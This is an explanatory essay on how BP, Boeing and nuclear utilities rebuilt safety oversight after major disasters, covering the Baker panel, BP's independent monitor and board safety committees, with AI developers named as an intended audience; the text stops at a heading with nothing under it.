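# Safety governance reforms at BP, Boeing and nuclear utilities after disasters, and their lessons for AI developers

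## The accidents and the people who oversee safety in a company

Safety governance determines who may run a hazardous operation, who checks on them and who can overrule them. Companies often rebuild it after a disaster by forming a committee of directors, inviting an outside panel, appointing a monitor or creating a central safety department. The oil company BP, the aircraft maker Boeing, the US nuclear utilities and the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) have all done some version of this, and accident reports, inspections and court records now cover how the new bodies performed. Companies that build advanced AI face a similar design problem with much less experience.

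### Five accidents

Three Mile Island is a nuclear power station near Middletown, Pennsylvania. At about 4 a.m. on March 28, 1979, the pumps supplying water to one reactor's steam generators stopped. The reactor shut itself down, pressure rose, and a relief valve opened and stuck open. Control room instruments showed the valve as closed, so the operators did not know that cooling water was escaping as steam. Another gauge led them to think the system was too full, so they cut back the emergency water. Part of the core melted. The U.S. Department of Energy (2022) attributes no deaths or injuries to the accident. People in the area received on average about 1 millirem of extra radiation, compared with about 6 from a chest X-ray, according to the *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident* by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which regulates US reactors.

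On March 23, 2005, workers at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, were restarting a processing unit after a month of maintenance. They pumped flammable liquid into a 170-foot tower for more than three hours without drawing any out, while the level indicator wrongly showed the level falling. The tower overflowed, relief valves opened, and the liquid shot out of a vent stack of 1950s design and formed a vapor cloud, which an idling pickup truck probably ignited. The explosion killed 15 contractors and injured 180 people. The contractors who died were in and around temporary trailers, some of which BP had placed as close as 121 feet from the equipment. This account comes from *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007) by the U.S. Chemical Safety Board, a federal agency that investigates chemical accidents and has no power to punish.

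The Deepwater Horizon was a drilling rig that the contractor Transocean owned and operated. On April 20, 2010, its crew was plugging BP's Macondo well, about 50 miles off Louisiana, so that a production facility could return to it later. The cement at the bottom had not sealed the well, but BP and Transocean personnel misread a pressure test and concluded that it had. The crew then removed the heavy drilling mud that was holding back the oil and gas, which flowed up the well for almost an hour without anyone noticing. By the time the crew closed the blowout preventer, a set of valves on the sea floor, gas was already above it. The explosions and fire killed 11 people and seriously injured 17, and the rig sank. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Drilling Rig Explosion and Fire at the Macondo Well* (2016) puts the spill at a reported 4 million barrels.

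On March 11, 2011, a magnitude 9.0 earthquake cut off grid power to Fukushima Daiichi, a TEPCO nuclear plant on Japan's Pacific coast. The tsunami that followed flooded most of the plant's backup generators and electrical equipment, and the operators could not keep the reactors cool. Three cores melted, and hydrogen explosions wrecked reactor buildings. The tsunami drowned two workers at the plant. Nobody died of acute radiation sickness, though the Japanese government later accepted one worker's fatal lung cancer as radiation-related. Officials have linked more than 2,000 deaths in Fukushima Prefecture to the hardships of evacuation and displacement.

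Two Boeing 737 MAX planes crashed within five months. Lion Air Flight 610 fell into the Java Sea on October 29, 2018, killing all 189 people on board, and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed near Addis Ababa on March 10, 2019, killing all 157. On both flights, a faulty reading from a single sensor caused flight-control software to push the nose down repeatedly, and the pilots could not recover. The Delaware decision *In re The Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation* (Zurn, 2026) puts the combined toll at 346.

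### Who decides about safety

Most of the decisions that affect safety fall to line management, the chain of managers responsible for production, from the shop floor or control room up to the chief executive. Many are nominally about something else, such as a repair schedule or a budget. In late 2004, BP's refining executives ordered a 25 percent budget cut for the following year. The manager of the Texas City refinery objected that the plant was in too poor a condition for the cut, and got less than half of it reversed.

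Safety staff work alongside this chain. They investigate incidents, audit plants, and maintain the safety management system, the company's written procedures for finding, rating and controlling hazards and checking the controls. Usually they advise and a line manager decides. In August 2004 the process safety manager at Texas City told plant managers that their site accounted for more than 90 percent of BP's refining losses from process accidents so far that year. Nobody at the meeting had final authority over the refinery's budget. Safety staff may also depend on the manager they are checking for their pay and promotion. An independent reporting line is meant to deal with this by having safety staff answer to someone outside the production chain, such as a chief engineer or a committee of directors.

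Shareholders elect a company's board of directors, which selects and supervises the chief executive and other senior managers. William Allen, a Delaware judge whom the U.S. Chemical Safety Board quotes in its Macondo report, complained in 1992 that many boards chose executives, set their pay and then stepped back. He thought directors had a duty to monitor management continually and "in an informed way". This duty is demanding at a company with explosive hazards. The Chemical Safety Board's investigators concluded that directors need timely information about major accident risk, and that at least some need enough technical training to judge whether that information is sufficient. Directors' legal liability is narrower. In August 2026, Zurn dismissed a shareholder suit against Boeing's directors, holding that Delaware law does not make them liable merely because a general risk came to pass.

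A full board has many other subjects to cover, so it may delegate safety oversight to a board safety committee made up of a few directors. Boeing's committee met at least 23 times between January 2022 and July 2024. Such a committee has the standing to question a chief executive, but its meetings last only hours and it depends heavily on management's reports.

The regulator is outside the company. GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), from the audit agency of the US Congress, describes the usual arrangement, in which a nuclear plant's operator has the primary responsibility for running it safely, while the NRC writes rules, licenses and inspects plants, and can order a shutdown. In US aviation, the regulator also lets some of a manufacturer's own employees approve designs on its behalf. Regulators can miss a great deal. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which enforces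 safety rules in American workplaces, inspected Texas City several times in the years before the explosion, mostly in response to deaths there, but did not identify the likelihood of a catastrophe. Its national inspection effort concentrated on sites with high injury rates, which turned out to be the wrong measure for finding that kind of risk.

### Process safety and personal safety

Process safety means preventing fires, explosions and releases from hazardous equipment, for instance by making sure that a tower of flammable liquid cannot overflow. Personal safety means preventing slips, falls and other injuries to individuals, for instance by having a worker on a scaffold wear a harness. A company can be good at one and bad at the other.

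The standard measure of personal safety is the recordable injury rate, which OSHA defines as the number of injuries and illnesses per 100 full-time workers per year. Texas City had about 1,800 BP employees, so a rate of 1.0 there would mean 18 cases a year. Better gloves and handrails might prevent nine cuts, sprains and falls, which would halve the rate even if a broken level alarm was never repaired. Explosions rarely affect the rate because a plant might go decades without one. BP's version of the rate included deaths but counted each one the same as any other injury.

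At Texas City, one kind of safety improved while the other got worse. In July 2004 the refinery's managers reported their "best ever" injury rate to a visiting BP executive. Yet leaks and spills from equipment had risen from 399 in 2002 to 607 in 2004. BP tracked that number but did not use it to manage safety. Senior executives considered intervening further at the refinery, but one of them told investigators that they held back because injury rates had improved.

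When BP's Texas City refinery exploded in 2005, contractors there had just come back from a lunch celebrating their good injury record. In 2010, BP and Transocean officials flew out to the Deepwater Horizon partly to praise its crew for having no lost-time injuries, and were on board when the well blew out (Insurance Journal, 2012).

Injury rates are still useful for preventing injuries, and they are easy to collect, since anyone can see that a colleague is not wearing safety glasses, whereas a failing valve may show no outward sign. Process safety needs different measures. Lagging indicators count accidents and releases after they happen, while leading indicators measure the state of the safeguards beforehand, such as the share of equipment inspections that are overdue. A company can adopt these indicators only on paper. BP's 2009 safety report for the Gulf of Mexico had lines for overdue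 inspections and tests and for completed assessments of major accident risk, but no figures for either.

### Why companies respond with new oversight bodies

Investigators have argued for decades that replacing the valve and retraining the operator after an explosion is not enough, because the next accident will involve a different failure. According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board, studies of major accidents typically find that someone in the organization knew of the danger, but the people with the power to act either never heard about it or heard and did nothing. If that is right, the remedy is to bring warnings to someone independent enough of production to take them seriously and powerful enough to act on them.

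Before the Three Mile Island accident, a warning was never heard. In September 1977, the same kind of valve that later stuck open at Three Mile Island stuck open at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant with a reactor from the same manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox. Operators there also interfered with the emergency cooling. Thirteen months before the accident, a senior engineer at the manufacturer urged that operators get clearer instructions, but the President's Commission that investigated the accident said the warning "fell between the cracks". These valves had stuck open nine times at plants with Babcock & Wilcox reactors, and the company had not told its customers.

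There was a similar gap before Deepwater Horizon. In December 2009 oil and gas surged up a well onto another Transocean rig, in the North Sea, an incident that "eerily foretold" the Deepwater Horizon blowout, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *BP, Transocean faulted over preventive efforts in gulf spill* (2012). Transocean wrote an advisory about the incident but, according to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board, did not share it with the Deepwater Horizon's crew or anyone else outside the North Sea. In March 2010 the Deepwater Horizon's crew was slow to respond to signs of an influx into the well. BP investigated that event only as a geological problem, to reduce lost drilling time.

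Texas City is harder to explain as a failure of communication. The reports that went to BP's executives and directors did leave out the refinery's three major accidents of 2004. But at a meeting in Houston in February 2005, the refinery's managers told two senior refining executives about the previous year's deaths, the poor condition of the equipment and a survey in which workers described an "exceptional degree of fear of catastrophic incidents". The following month, the refinery's own safety plan warned that someone would probably be killed at the site within 12 to 18 months. The explosion came eight days later. These executives had the power to act, but they were not independent, because they were also responsible for the budget cuts.

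Hindsight makes this theory look stronger than it is. Investigators with subpoenas and a year to read can nearly always find a memo that predicted the accident. Nobody makes a comparable search for memos that predicted accidents that never happened, so it is hard to know whether an independent body, reading everything at the time, would have picked out the right one. Companies also create oversight bodies for reasons that have little to do with the theory. BP convened its outside panel after Texas City because the U.S. Chemical Safety Board urged it to, and Boeing agreed to some of its reforms to settle a suit by its shareholders. An agency or a plaintiff can ask for a new committee and verify that it was created, but changed conduct is much harder to verify, so the creation of an oversight body is weak evidence that a company has become safer.

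### Four questions for judging an oversight body

A safety body's title is a poor guide to its strength. A "safety committee" may be a group of directors with its own engineers, or a meeting where attendees are shown slides. Four questions help to distinguish strong bodies from weak ones.

1. What part of the company does it cover? Major hazards often sit in several divisions with separate managers. BP's panel after Texas City examined the company's five US refineries, as the U.S. Department of Energy (2007) noted in an advisory to its own facilities. The next disaster happened on a drilling rig.

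2. What information reaches it, and from whom? Each layer of management that summarizes a report can average away the one bad plant. A body that hears only from executives will learn what those executives know and choose to pass on. Inspectors of its own, or direct contact with the workforce, give it some means of checking.

3. What can it stop or change? Some bodies can only advise. Others can publish their findings, require a response by a deadline, control part of a budget or halt an operation. Formal power is only part of the answer, because a body that has never used its power to halt work may find that nobody expects it to.

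4. Who can weaken or end it? A monitor's term may expire, or a chief executive may dismiss the safety chief. Less visible changes can have the same effect. At Texas City the company cut the central training staff from 28 people to eight. In 2003 it also stopped counting overdue process safety work in the formula for bonuses. The refinery had completed 95 percent of that work on time in 2002, and by 2004 the figure was 79 percent.

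## An outside panel examines the company: BP after Texas City

On August 17, 2005, less than five months after the explosion at Texas City, the U.S. Chemical Safety Board (CSB) asked BP's directors to commission an independent panel to review the company's safety culture and its oversight of its US refineries. The agency had never before marked a recommendation "urgent" or issued one before finishing an investigation, according to its *CSB Issues Urgent Safety Recommendation to BP Global Board* (2005). Two more accidents at the refinery had alarmed the agency: a hydrogen fire on July 28 that did $30 million of damage, and a gas release on August 10. Nearby residents had to take shelter both times. Investigators had also learned that most of the last 17 startups of the tower involved in the explosion had produced abnormally high pressures and liquid levels, and that nobody had investigated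 those startups as near misses.

The agency recommended that BP pay for the panel, appoint a chair from outside the company, and include workers' representatives and experts from fields such as aviation and nuclear energy. The agency's chairman named the board that investigated the 2003 loss of the space shuttle Columbia as a model. The agency would not sit on the panel but would publicly track BP's progress. BP accepted the recommendation the same day.

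### Who chose the panel and who paid for it

BP's chief executive, John Browne, appointed the 11 members of the BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), usually called the Baker panel after its chair, former US secretary of state James Baker. The members included a retired admiral who had directed the US Navy's reactor program, a safety official from the refinery workers' union, a former member of the Chemical Safety Board, a professor of system safety, and retired executives from DuPont and ConocoPhillips.

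BP picked and paid the panel's members, which could have biased the report in its favor. The panel's charter contained some protections against this. Members had to be free of ties to BP that could affect their judgment, although Browne decided whether they were. The panel could remove a member only by majority vote and for good cause. It hired its own lawyers and consultants at BP's expense. BP could comment on the report and ask for factual corrections, but the panel controlled the text.

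These protections seem to have worked, since the panel criticized Browne, who had appointed its members. He was well known for his speeches on climate change, and the panel wrote that BP's refineries would probably have been safer if he had shown comparable leadership on process safety.

### How the panel gathered evidence

Panel members toured all five US refineries and held a public meeting near each one. They and their staff interviewed more than 700 people. Hourly workers spoke without a BP lawyer or union representative in the room, and the panel's staff assured them that BP would not learn what they had said. BP's lawyers attended the interviews with senior managers. Nobody testified under oath. BP supplied some 340,000 pages of documents but withheld legally privileged papers, most records about individual employees and a few items it considered sensitive. The panel had no subpoena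 power, so it could not compel BP to hand these over.

The panel also hired process safety consultants, who spent two weeks at each of four refineries. They checked a sample of equipment and records against regulations, industry standards and BP's own rules to see whether the safety systems operated in practice or were only "paper systems". For Texas City, BP asked the panel to rely on an audit already under way as part of a settlement with OSHA. The panel agreed, provided its consultants could watch the auditors and do extra work.

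In March 2006 the consultants found an urgent hazard at the refinery in Whiting, Indiana. Relief valves there protected a tower from excess pressure, and each valve had a rupture disk below it, a plate designed to burst first. Pressure trapped between a disk and its valve can stop the pair from working. The refinery's quarterly logs had shown trapped pressure at seven of the eight pairs for two years. Engineers had proposed a redesign in 1998, but the refinery dropped it, apparently because of budget and schedule pressure, and later let the responsible engineer go. Staff saw the failed disks mainly as a reliability problem. The refinery removed all the disks within two days after the consultants warned it of the hazard.

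The workforce survey was the panel's broadest source of evidence. In May 2006, 7,451 of 10,298 employees and contractors (72 percent) responded anonymously to 65 statements about process safety. The table shows the percentage of operators, who run the equipment, and of operations managers who disagreed with two statements. The first was that operational pressures do not lead to cutting corners on process safety. The second was that after an incident, management cares more about correcting hazards than about blame or discipline.

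| Refinery | "No cut corners": operators | "No cut corners": managers | "Hazards before blame": operators | "Hazards before blame": managers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cherry Point, Washington | 11 | 5 | 7 | 0 |
| Carson, California | 19 | 15 | 16 | 5 |
| Whiting, Indiana | 28 | 7 | 25 | 7 |
| Texas City, Texas | 35 | 16 | 46 | 17 |
| Toledo, Ohio | 49 | 14 | 50 | 5 |

Toledo's operators gave worse answers than those at Texas City, where BP had spent more than a year trying to repair its reputation with the workforce. Toledo also had the widest gap between operators' and managers' answers, and an executive who asked only the managers there would have been reassured.

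No other company's workers had taken the survey, so the Baker panel could not say whether BP was better or worse than its competitors. The survey also measured opinions, and favorable answers did not guarantee sound equipment. Workers at Cherry Point gave the most positive answers, and BP's records showed almost no overdue inspections there, but the panel's consultants found several vessels overdue for inspection and many overdue pipe inspections.

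### Injury rates as false reassurance

The panel's most important finding was that BP took improving injury rates as a sign that its refineries were controlling their major hazards. This belief affected pay. Before 2006, the only safety measure in the performance contract of BP's head of refining and marketing was the rate of injuries that kept people off work. The Texas City manager's 2005 contract had targets for injuries, vehicle accidents, oil spills and greenhouse gas emissions. Injury rates also counted toward bonuses for all refinery workers. Some refineries paid a bonus for finishing maintenance shutdowns on schedule, which the panel thought might encourage people to take risks.

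BP had understandable reasons to track injuries. US law required companies to record them, competitors compared their rates, and driving accidents caused 70 percent of deaths among BP's employees and contractors in 2003. The panel criticized BP for having paid almost no attention to process safety, not for tracking injuries, and it suspected that other refiners were making the same mistake.

After three accidents in 2000 at its complex in Grangemouth, Scotland, BP had already told the British safety regulator that injury figures could "provide a false sense of security". In 2003 BP's central safety staff told the board committee responsible for safety that they would start reporting on overdue inspections and leaks, but their report the following year had no figures for either.

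The Texas City refinery counted 1,788 overdue inspections in 2004. But BP combined its refineries' data as reports moved up the company, so the reports that reached the head of refining and marketing did not show any refinery's results separately. The refineries also counted differently. Some logged a whole piping system as one overdue inspection, while others logged every point where an inspector should have measured the pipe's thickness. The directors relied on what management presented to them, so they had little chance of spotting the problem.

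Workers' warnings might have corrected the picture, but many workers at Texas City and Toledo said incidents went unreported because people feared blame. BP's anonymous hotline received only two process safety concerns from all five refineries in 2005. Texas City had also gone through eight managers in six years. BP employed plenty of process safety specialists, but they were scattered across the company, and none had a senior post devoted to process safety in refining. Three executives who were also responsible for budgets and production made the most important decisions about the refineries.

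The panel found signs of strain at all five sites. In the first half of 2006, the ten Texas City workers with the most overtime each worked 87 to 121 percent more than their normal hours.

### The ten recommendations

Several of the ten recommendations concerned the day-to-day safety of refineries. The panel asked BP to build a single management system for process safety, train everyone from executives to contractors, and earn enough trust that workers would report their own mistakes. It also wanted BP to become an industry leader in process safety. The recommendations on leadership, indicators, auditing and board monitoring dealt more directly with oversight.

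**Leadership.** The panel wanted BP's directors and executives to set measurable goals for process safety and to back them with decisions about money, promotions and pay. It said that a "significant portion" of refining managers' pay, and of other refinery workers' bonuses, should depend on process safety results, and that each refinery manager's first priority should be to operate safely. The panel also recommended appointing a full-time process safety leader senior enough to influence major financial decisions. This leader would report both to a refining line manager and to the head of Safety and Operations, a central department BP had created after the explosion, and so would be less independent than someone who reported only outside the refining line. The panel did not propose giving the leader a veto. It wanted line managers to keep primary responsibility for safety.

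**Indicators.** The panel wanted BP to adopt a set of leading and lagging indicators within six months rather than wait for perfect ones. To start, it suggested an index that counts fires, explosions, hazardous releases, and injuries and deaths from process accidents, with each death counting as ten. In its worked example, a plant with 400 employees has ten fires, three injuries, one death, one large release of flammable material and eight reportable chemical releases in a year. The total is 10 + 3 + 10 + 1 + 8 = 32. Dividing by the 800,000 hours worked and multiplying by 200,000 (the hours 100 employees work in a year) gives an index of 8.0. The standard injury rate for the same events would be 1.0. The index is a lagging indicator, so BP would also need leading ones.

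BP had relied mainly on its own auditors, who concentrated on whether each refinery had the systems that the law required. They often found the same problems again. In 2001, for example, they reported that Texas City had missed many inspection deadlines for relief systems, pressure vessels and storage tanks, and in 2004 they reported similar failures. The panel asked BP to audit what people actually did in the field and to bring in outside teams periodically. It also recommended that executives be told about missed repair deadlines and that someone from outside the refinery confirm each repair.

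The panel asked BP's directors to oversee the reforms themselves and to consider whether they needed more expertise to challenge management's reports. It also asked them to employ an independent monitor for at least five years, who would report to them annually on BP's progress. The panel wanted BP to publish those reports and its process safety results as prominently as its injury and environmental figures.

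### The dispute over cost-cutting

The Baker panel was more cautious than the Chemical Safety Board in its conclusions about spending. It found that maintenance spending at Texas City fell 41 percent between 1992 and 1999, mostly under the previous owner, Amoco. BP then challenged each refinery to cut its budget by another 25 percent, and some figures suggest that Texas City came close. Budgets rose every year from 2002, but the panel thought BP had not moved urgently enough to make up for the earlier cuts. But it said it lacked the information to conclude whether BP had ever intentionally withheld money from safety.

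This was partly because the panel did not see detailed budget requests, so it could not tell which ones BP had refused. BP's budgets had no separate category for safety, and most of the refinery managers from 2000 to 2004 had left those posts. The executive in charge of refining said he knew of no case in which BP had denied a refinery money for a known safety problem, but he accepted that some refineries had received too little investment. The panel could not determine whether refinery managers had asked for less because they thought their superiors wanted them to.

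In October 2006, while the panel was still at work, the U.S. Chemical Safety Board released preliminary findings that corporate cost-cutting had contributed to the explosion. It added that BP executives had known about safety problems at Texas City beforehand. When the panel's report came out in January 2007, the agency praised it but was blunter about who was responsible, saying that "safety culture is created at the top".

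The panel considered whether BP had intended to underfund safety, while the agency considered what the cuts had done and what executives knew. Executives can order a percentage cut without rejecting any particular repair. Browne told employees in October 2006 that a business that makes do for long enough stops noticing what it lacks, and the panel generally agreed. But the agency's harsher view is more convincing on this point, because the Texas City manager did notice, and objected to the cut that executives ordered in late 2004.

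### The limits of the panel's remit

The charter required the panel to examine culture and oversight, and not to assign blame or repeat the search for the explosion's causes. These limits may have helped secure BP's cooperation while the company faced lawsuits, but they also discouraged the panel from asking who had approved which cuts.

The Chemical Safety Board's recommendation limited the panel to BP's five US refineries. That made sense in 2005, because the accidents had happened at a refinery and BP had acquired four of the five through mergers. But the chief executive and directors whom the panel criticized also oversaw BP's drilling, and the panel had no mandate to look for the same weaknesses there. BP's safety staff had reported in 2003 that exploration and production was one of the few divisions using leading indicators, which may have made it seem less of a concern.

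The panel's role was also only advisory. BP had said it would act promptly on the recommendations, but the charter did not require BP to accept them and gave the panel no role after the report. The panel worried that BP would lose interest when refining profits fell or its management changed. It pointed out that the company had never fully applied the lessons of Grangemouth at its US refineries.

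## A monitor reports to the board: BP from 2007 to Deepwater Horizon

On May 1, 2007, Duane Wilson became BP's independent monitor, a post the Baker panel had asked the company to fill for at least five years. Wilson was a chemical engineer who had spent 40 years at the oil company Conoco, its former parent DuPont and its successor ConocoPhillips, mainly in refining and engineering. He had also served on the panel, so he knew the recommendations well but was judging a program he had helped design.

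BP (2007) announced that Wilson would report to the chairman of the board's Safety, Ethics and Environment Assurance Committee (SEEAC), a non-executive director, and that the committee would publish a report based on his assessment. His task was to track how far BP had carried out the panel's recommendations at its US refineries. His work did not cover drilling, and the announcement gave him no power to order repairs or stop work.

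### What the monitor reported

BP stated in its *Form 20-F* for 2009, an annual filing with US financial regulators, that it gave Wilson access to its sites, staff and documents and regularly sent him progress reports. He also presented to the full board that year.

According to BP, Wilson credited executives and directors with giving priority to safe operations in his second annual report, in 2009. He saw progress in training, safety audits, process safety measures and the introduction of a new safety management system. He also identified areas that needed more attention, but BP did not name them in the safety section of its filing. That omission makes the section a weak guide to what Wilson thought, since BP had an obvious interest in repeating his praise.

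BP could show its shareholders other signs of improvement. Its safety auditors had covered 94 of its businesses in three years, including all the major sites. Major incidents across the company fell from 21 in 2008 to eight in 2009. The chief executive, Tony Hayward, reported a 90 percent drop in major incidents in refining and marketing since 2005, but the U.S. Chemical Safety Board pointed out that he did not give the number of incidents. The first safety figure in his letter to shareholders was still the injury rate.

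### The directors' committee

SEEAC consisted entirely of directors from outside BP's management and oversaw the company's non-financial risks. In February 2010 its chairman was William Castell, a former head of GE Healthcare. The other four members had led large companies in consumer goods, mining and electric power. None had a professional background in offshore drilling.

The U.S. Chemical Safety Board had asked BP in 2007 to appoint an outside director with experience in refinery operations and process safety, and put that person on the committee. BP instead hired Wilson as an adviser and expanded the committee's role. The agency repeated its request in 2009, and BP still had no such director when the Macondo well blew out. The agency accepted BP's alternatives only in May 2016, after BP had added several directors with relevant experience, according to the agency's *Recommendations Status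 Change Summary*.

Wilson reported to the committee's chairman, managers updated the committee on the panel's recommendations, and BP's head of internal audit attended its meetings and could speak to the chairman privately. Every quarter the committee also received the "Orange Book", a set of safety indicators that BP created after hiring Wilson. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's investigators thought the committee's members might have to depend on BP's employees to tell them what the Orange Book left out.

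BP required each outside director to make at least one site visit a year, which gave directors some chance to see operations for themselves. The visits BP listed for 2009 were to its training programs at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and to a refinery, a marine terminal, a depot and a filling station in California. The incoming chairman, Carl-Henric Svanberg, visited Thunder Horse, the only drilling rig BP owned in the Gulf of Mexico. In January 2010 an outside consultant presented a favorable review of the board, but directors had told the consultant that they wanted to learn more about BP's businesses and how to evaluate risk.

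### The 2009 penalty at Texas City

Texas City was fully within Wilson's remit, so OSHA's 2009 inspection there is a useful outside check on the reforms. In September 2005, OSHA fined BP a then-record $21 million over the explosion, and BP agreed to find and correct the refinery's deficiencies. OSHA gave it until September 22, 2009, to finish. Claims Journal (2009) reported that BP was still behind that month on checks of pipe thickness in the crude oil unit that accounted for more than half of the refinery's capacity.

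OSHA spent six months checking the plant against BP's promises and carried out at least 17 inspections, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *BP Slammed with $87 Million Penalty, Largest OSHA Fine Ever* (2009). On October 30, OSHA proposed penalties of $87.4 million. According to the U.S. Department of Labor, OSHA's parent agency, $56.7 million of this was for 270 failures to correct known problems, at $7,000 a day for 30 days, or $210,000 each. The other $30.7 million was for 439 new violations that OSHA classed as willful, meaning committed knowingly or with plain indifference. Many involved pressure relief systems, the kind of equipment that had released the fuel in 2005. OSHA also found that BP had still not determined which alarms in each unit were critical to process safety.

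BP contested the penalties. The refinery's manager, Keith Casey, called its efforts "among the most strenuous and comprehensive that the refining industry has ever seen", quoted in Claims Journal's *BP Refinery in Texas Hit with Record $87 Million Fine* (2009). But two more workers had died there in 2008. In January the top of a large steel filter housing blew off and killed a supervisor, and in October a front-end loader struck and pinned a contractor.

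In August 2010 BP agreed to pay $50.6 million over the uncorrected problems and to allocate $500 million to a refinery safety program running until March 2012, according to OSHA's *BP Settlement Agreement Fact Sheet*. In July 2012 it paid another $13 million to settle 409 of the 439 willful violations. Claims Journal's *BP Pays $13M to Settle Texas Refinery Safety Probe* (2012) noted that the deal removed a major obstacle to BP's plan to sell the refinery.

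Federal agencies disagreed about how bad this record was. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board concluded that "little changed" in BP's management of Texas City after the explosion. The U.S. Department of Labor wrote in 2012 that BP had made improvements by 2009 but had failed to correct a number of items. The number of violations does not resolve this disagreement, because it does not show what share of the original problems BP had fixed. Still, 270 uncorrected problems are hard to reconcile with the "sustained focus" on safety that, by BP's account, Wilson acknowledged in the same year. The discrepancy may exist partly because Wilson was tracking progress on ten broad recommendations, while OSHA's inspectors were checking whether particular equipment met the standard.

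### What had reached drilling by April 2010

BP extended its reforms beyond refineries. In 2008 it began to introduce the Operating Management System (OMS), a company-wide safety management system that gave much more weight to process safety than its predecessor had. BP reported that by the end of 2009 OMS was running at about 80 percent of the operations for which it was planned, including those in the Gulf of Mexico.

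The Gulf's drilling department was further behind than this suggested. One employee told the U.S. Chemical Safety Board that it had "just started this year" (2010) with OMS. The department assessed the Macondo well's risks with an older method, Beyond the Best, which BP had developed in 2001 to make drilling more efficient. The planners listed what might go wrong and rated each item by its possible effects, including cost and delay as well as harm to people.

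The planners rated the loss of well control only by its cost, which they put at $1 million to $3 million. They seem to have been thinking of having to abandon and redrill the well, not of a blowout. That estimate made it a medium risk, for which the department required further precautions only "where cost beneficial". The planners accepted the risk and added no precautions. BP later agreed to pay $18.7 billion to settle with the US government over the spill.

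Some BP staff had already seen that the method was inadequate, and wrote in a January 2010 draft plan that the department's risk lists often left out major accidents. The planners finished Macondo's list later that month without correcting it, and BP did not expect its Gulf business to adopt the company's newer risk standard until June. BP had also issued a new drilling manual in October 2008 but did not begin training its Gulf well supervisors to use it until April 14, 2010, six days before the blowout.

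This delay affected what managers and directors could learn. The manual required staff to report every well control incident, including kicks, which are flows of oil or gas into a well that can lead to a blowout. BP's staff did not enter the March 2010 kick at Macondo in the company's reporting system. A BP supervisor later said that nobody in the deepwater Gulf normally entered kicks in the system, and that he had not known about the requirement.

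The Orange Book would not have alerted the directors either. It combined BP's exploration and production results worldwide, set no targets, and included no measures of the condition of safety-critical equipment. The Gulf business had its own report, the "Maroon Book", which did not count kicks, although several rigs working for BP had experienced them. It gave injury rates for contractors but no process safety index for them. For 2009 it recorded 11 incidents that could have been far worse, only one of which BP classed as a process safety incident.

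### Oversight of a contractor's rig

BP applied its new safety measures less fully to hired rigs, such as Transocean's Deepwater Horizon, than to its own. It had a procedure, the Major Accident Risk process, for studying the likelihood and consequences of major accidents. In January 2010 BP staff identified blowouts as one of the two greatest dangers in Gulf drilling and put the Deepwater Horizon in the high-risk category. But they never did this study for that rig or any other hired one, and they planned precautions only for rigs that BP owned. At the time, Transocean handled three-quarters of BP's drilling from mobile rigs worldwide.

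A joint study could have used Transocean's own records. In a 2009 report, Transocean said its "biggest concern" was incidents in which gas got into the riser, the pipe between the rig and the sea floor, and drove fluid out. Six had occurred in the previous year. Transocean recommended treating every sign of a kick as real and closing the well quickly.

BP and Transocean had agreed that Transocean's safety management system would govern work on the rig, and that a "bridging document" would address any gaps between that system and BP's. The document was five pages long, and its main table covered six subjects. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board judged that five of them, including fall protection and protective equipment, were about personal safety. In February 2010 a BP team found that most of the company's bridging documents with contractors were outdated or poorly understood.

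The contract was outdated too. BP's September 2009 amendment added terms from the safety program that OMS had replaced the year before. An attachment contained some process safety requirements, but they would not take effect until September 2010.

In May 2008, two years before the Deepwater Horizon blowout, staff gave BP's drilling leaders a presentation that drew on the Baker report. It suggested that BP and its contractors list every safeguard against a blowout and agree who would maintain each one. Investigators found little evidence that anyone at BP pursued the idea with its contractors.

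### Limited scope or unchanged priorities

The more favorable of two readings of this record is that BP's reforms worked in its refineries but had not properly reached drilling. The refineries had an outside monitor, were all using OMS and, by BP's figures, were having far fewer major incidents. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board later judged that BP was effectively reporting leading and lagging indicators to senior executives in response to one of the agency's Texas City recommendations. Drilling in the Gulf had no comparable monitor, and its planners were still using a risk method that predated the Texas City explosion.

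The harsher reading is that BP had not changed how it weighed cost against risk in any part of the company. A former vice president of drilling testified to "incredible pressure" to cut costs in 2008 and 2009, and said he had "slashed hundreds of millions of costs" while increasing production. The executive who held the post at the time of the blowout told investigators that his performance contract had several cost goals but none for process safety, much as the Baker panel had found in refining. In a list of questions that BP did not answer, ProPublica (2010) described budget cuts that continued into 2010. It also asked why BP's Alaska subsidiary had moved its safety team to a lower tier of management and ended the team's direct line to the subsidiary's president.

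The U.S. Chemical Safety Board also cited Svanberg's letter to shareholders, in which he wrote that BP "must never shrink from taking on difficult challenges". The quotation proves little, because he promised in the same sentence that the board would be vigilant about risk.

The favorable reading does not explain why BP left hundreds of hazards uncorrected at Texas City, where the reforms applied in full. BP also intended OMS to cover drilling and hired rigs but did not apply it to the Deepwater Horizon, so the scope of the reforms does not fully explain the gap in drilling.

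But the harsher reading goes too far. OSHA acknowledged improvements at Texas City, and its citations do not show that BP left the remaining work undone to save money. The evidence that cost concerns affected safety is much stronger for drilling, but BP was not unusual there. When regulators audited North Sea rigs in 2012 and 2013, they found that companies often measured drilling progress and efficiency but paid little attention to well control.

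The evidence best fits a position between the two. BP changed how it measured and reported process safety faster than it changed what it asked of its managers. Wilson and the directors could ask about a hazard, but the drilling executives who decided how much to spend on it were still working to cost targets.

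## A central safety department with power over operations: BP after Deepwater Horizon

On September 29, 2010, two days before Robert Dudley became BP's chief executive, the company announced a new central safety department, Safety and Operational Risk (S&OR). Andy Inglis, whose exploration and production division had drilled the Macondo well, would leave, and BP would split his division into three businesses reporting directly to Dudley. Dudley wanted people outside the drilling managers' chain of command to be able to overrule those managers on hazards.

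BP had already created a central safety department after Texas City, and Mark Bly headed it. Dudley put Bly in charge of the new one as well. A BP spokesman said Bly would have more power than earlier safety chiefs because his representatives in each business unit could intervene, Claims Journal reported.

### What the department could do

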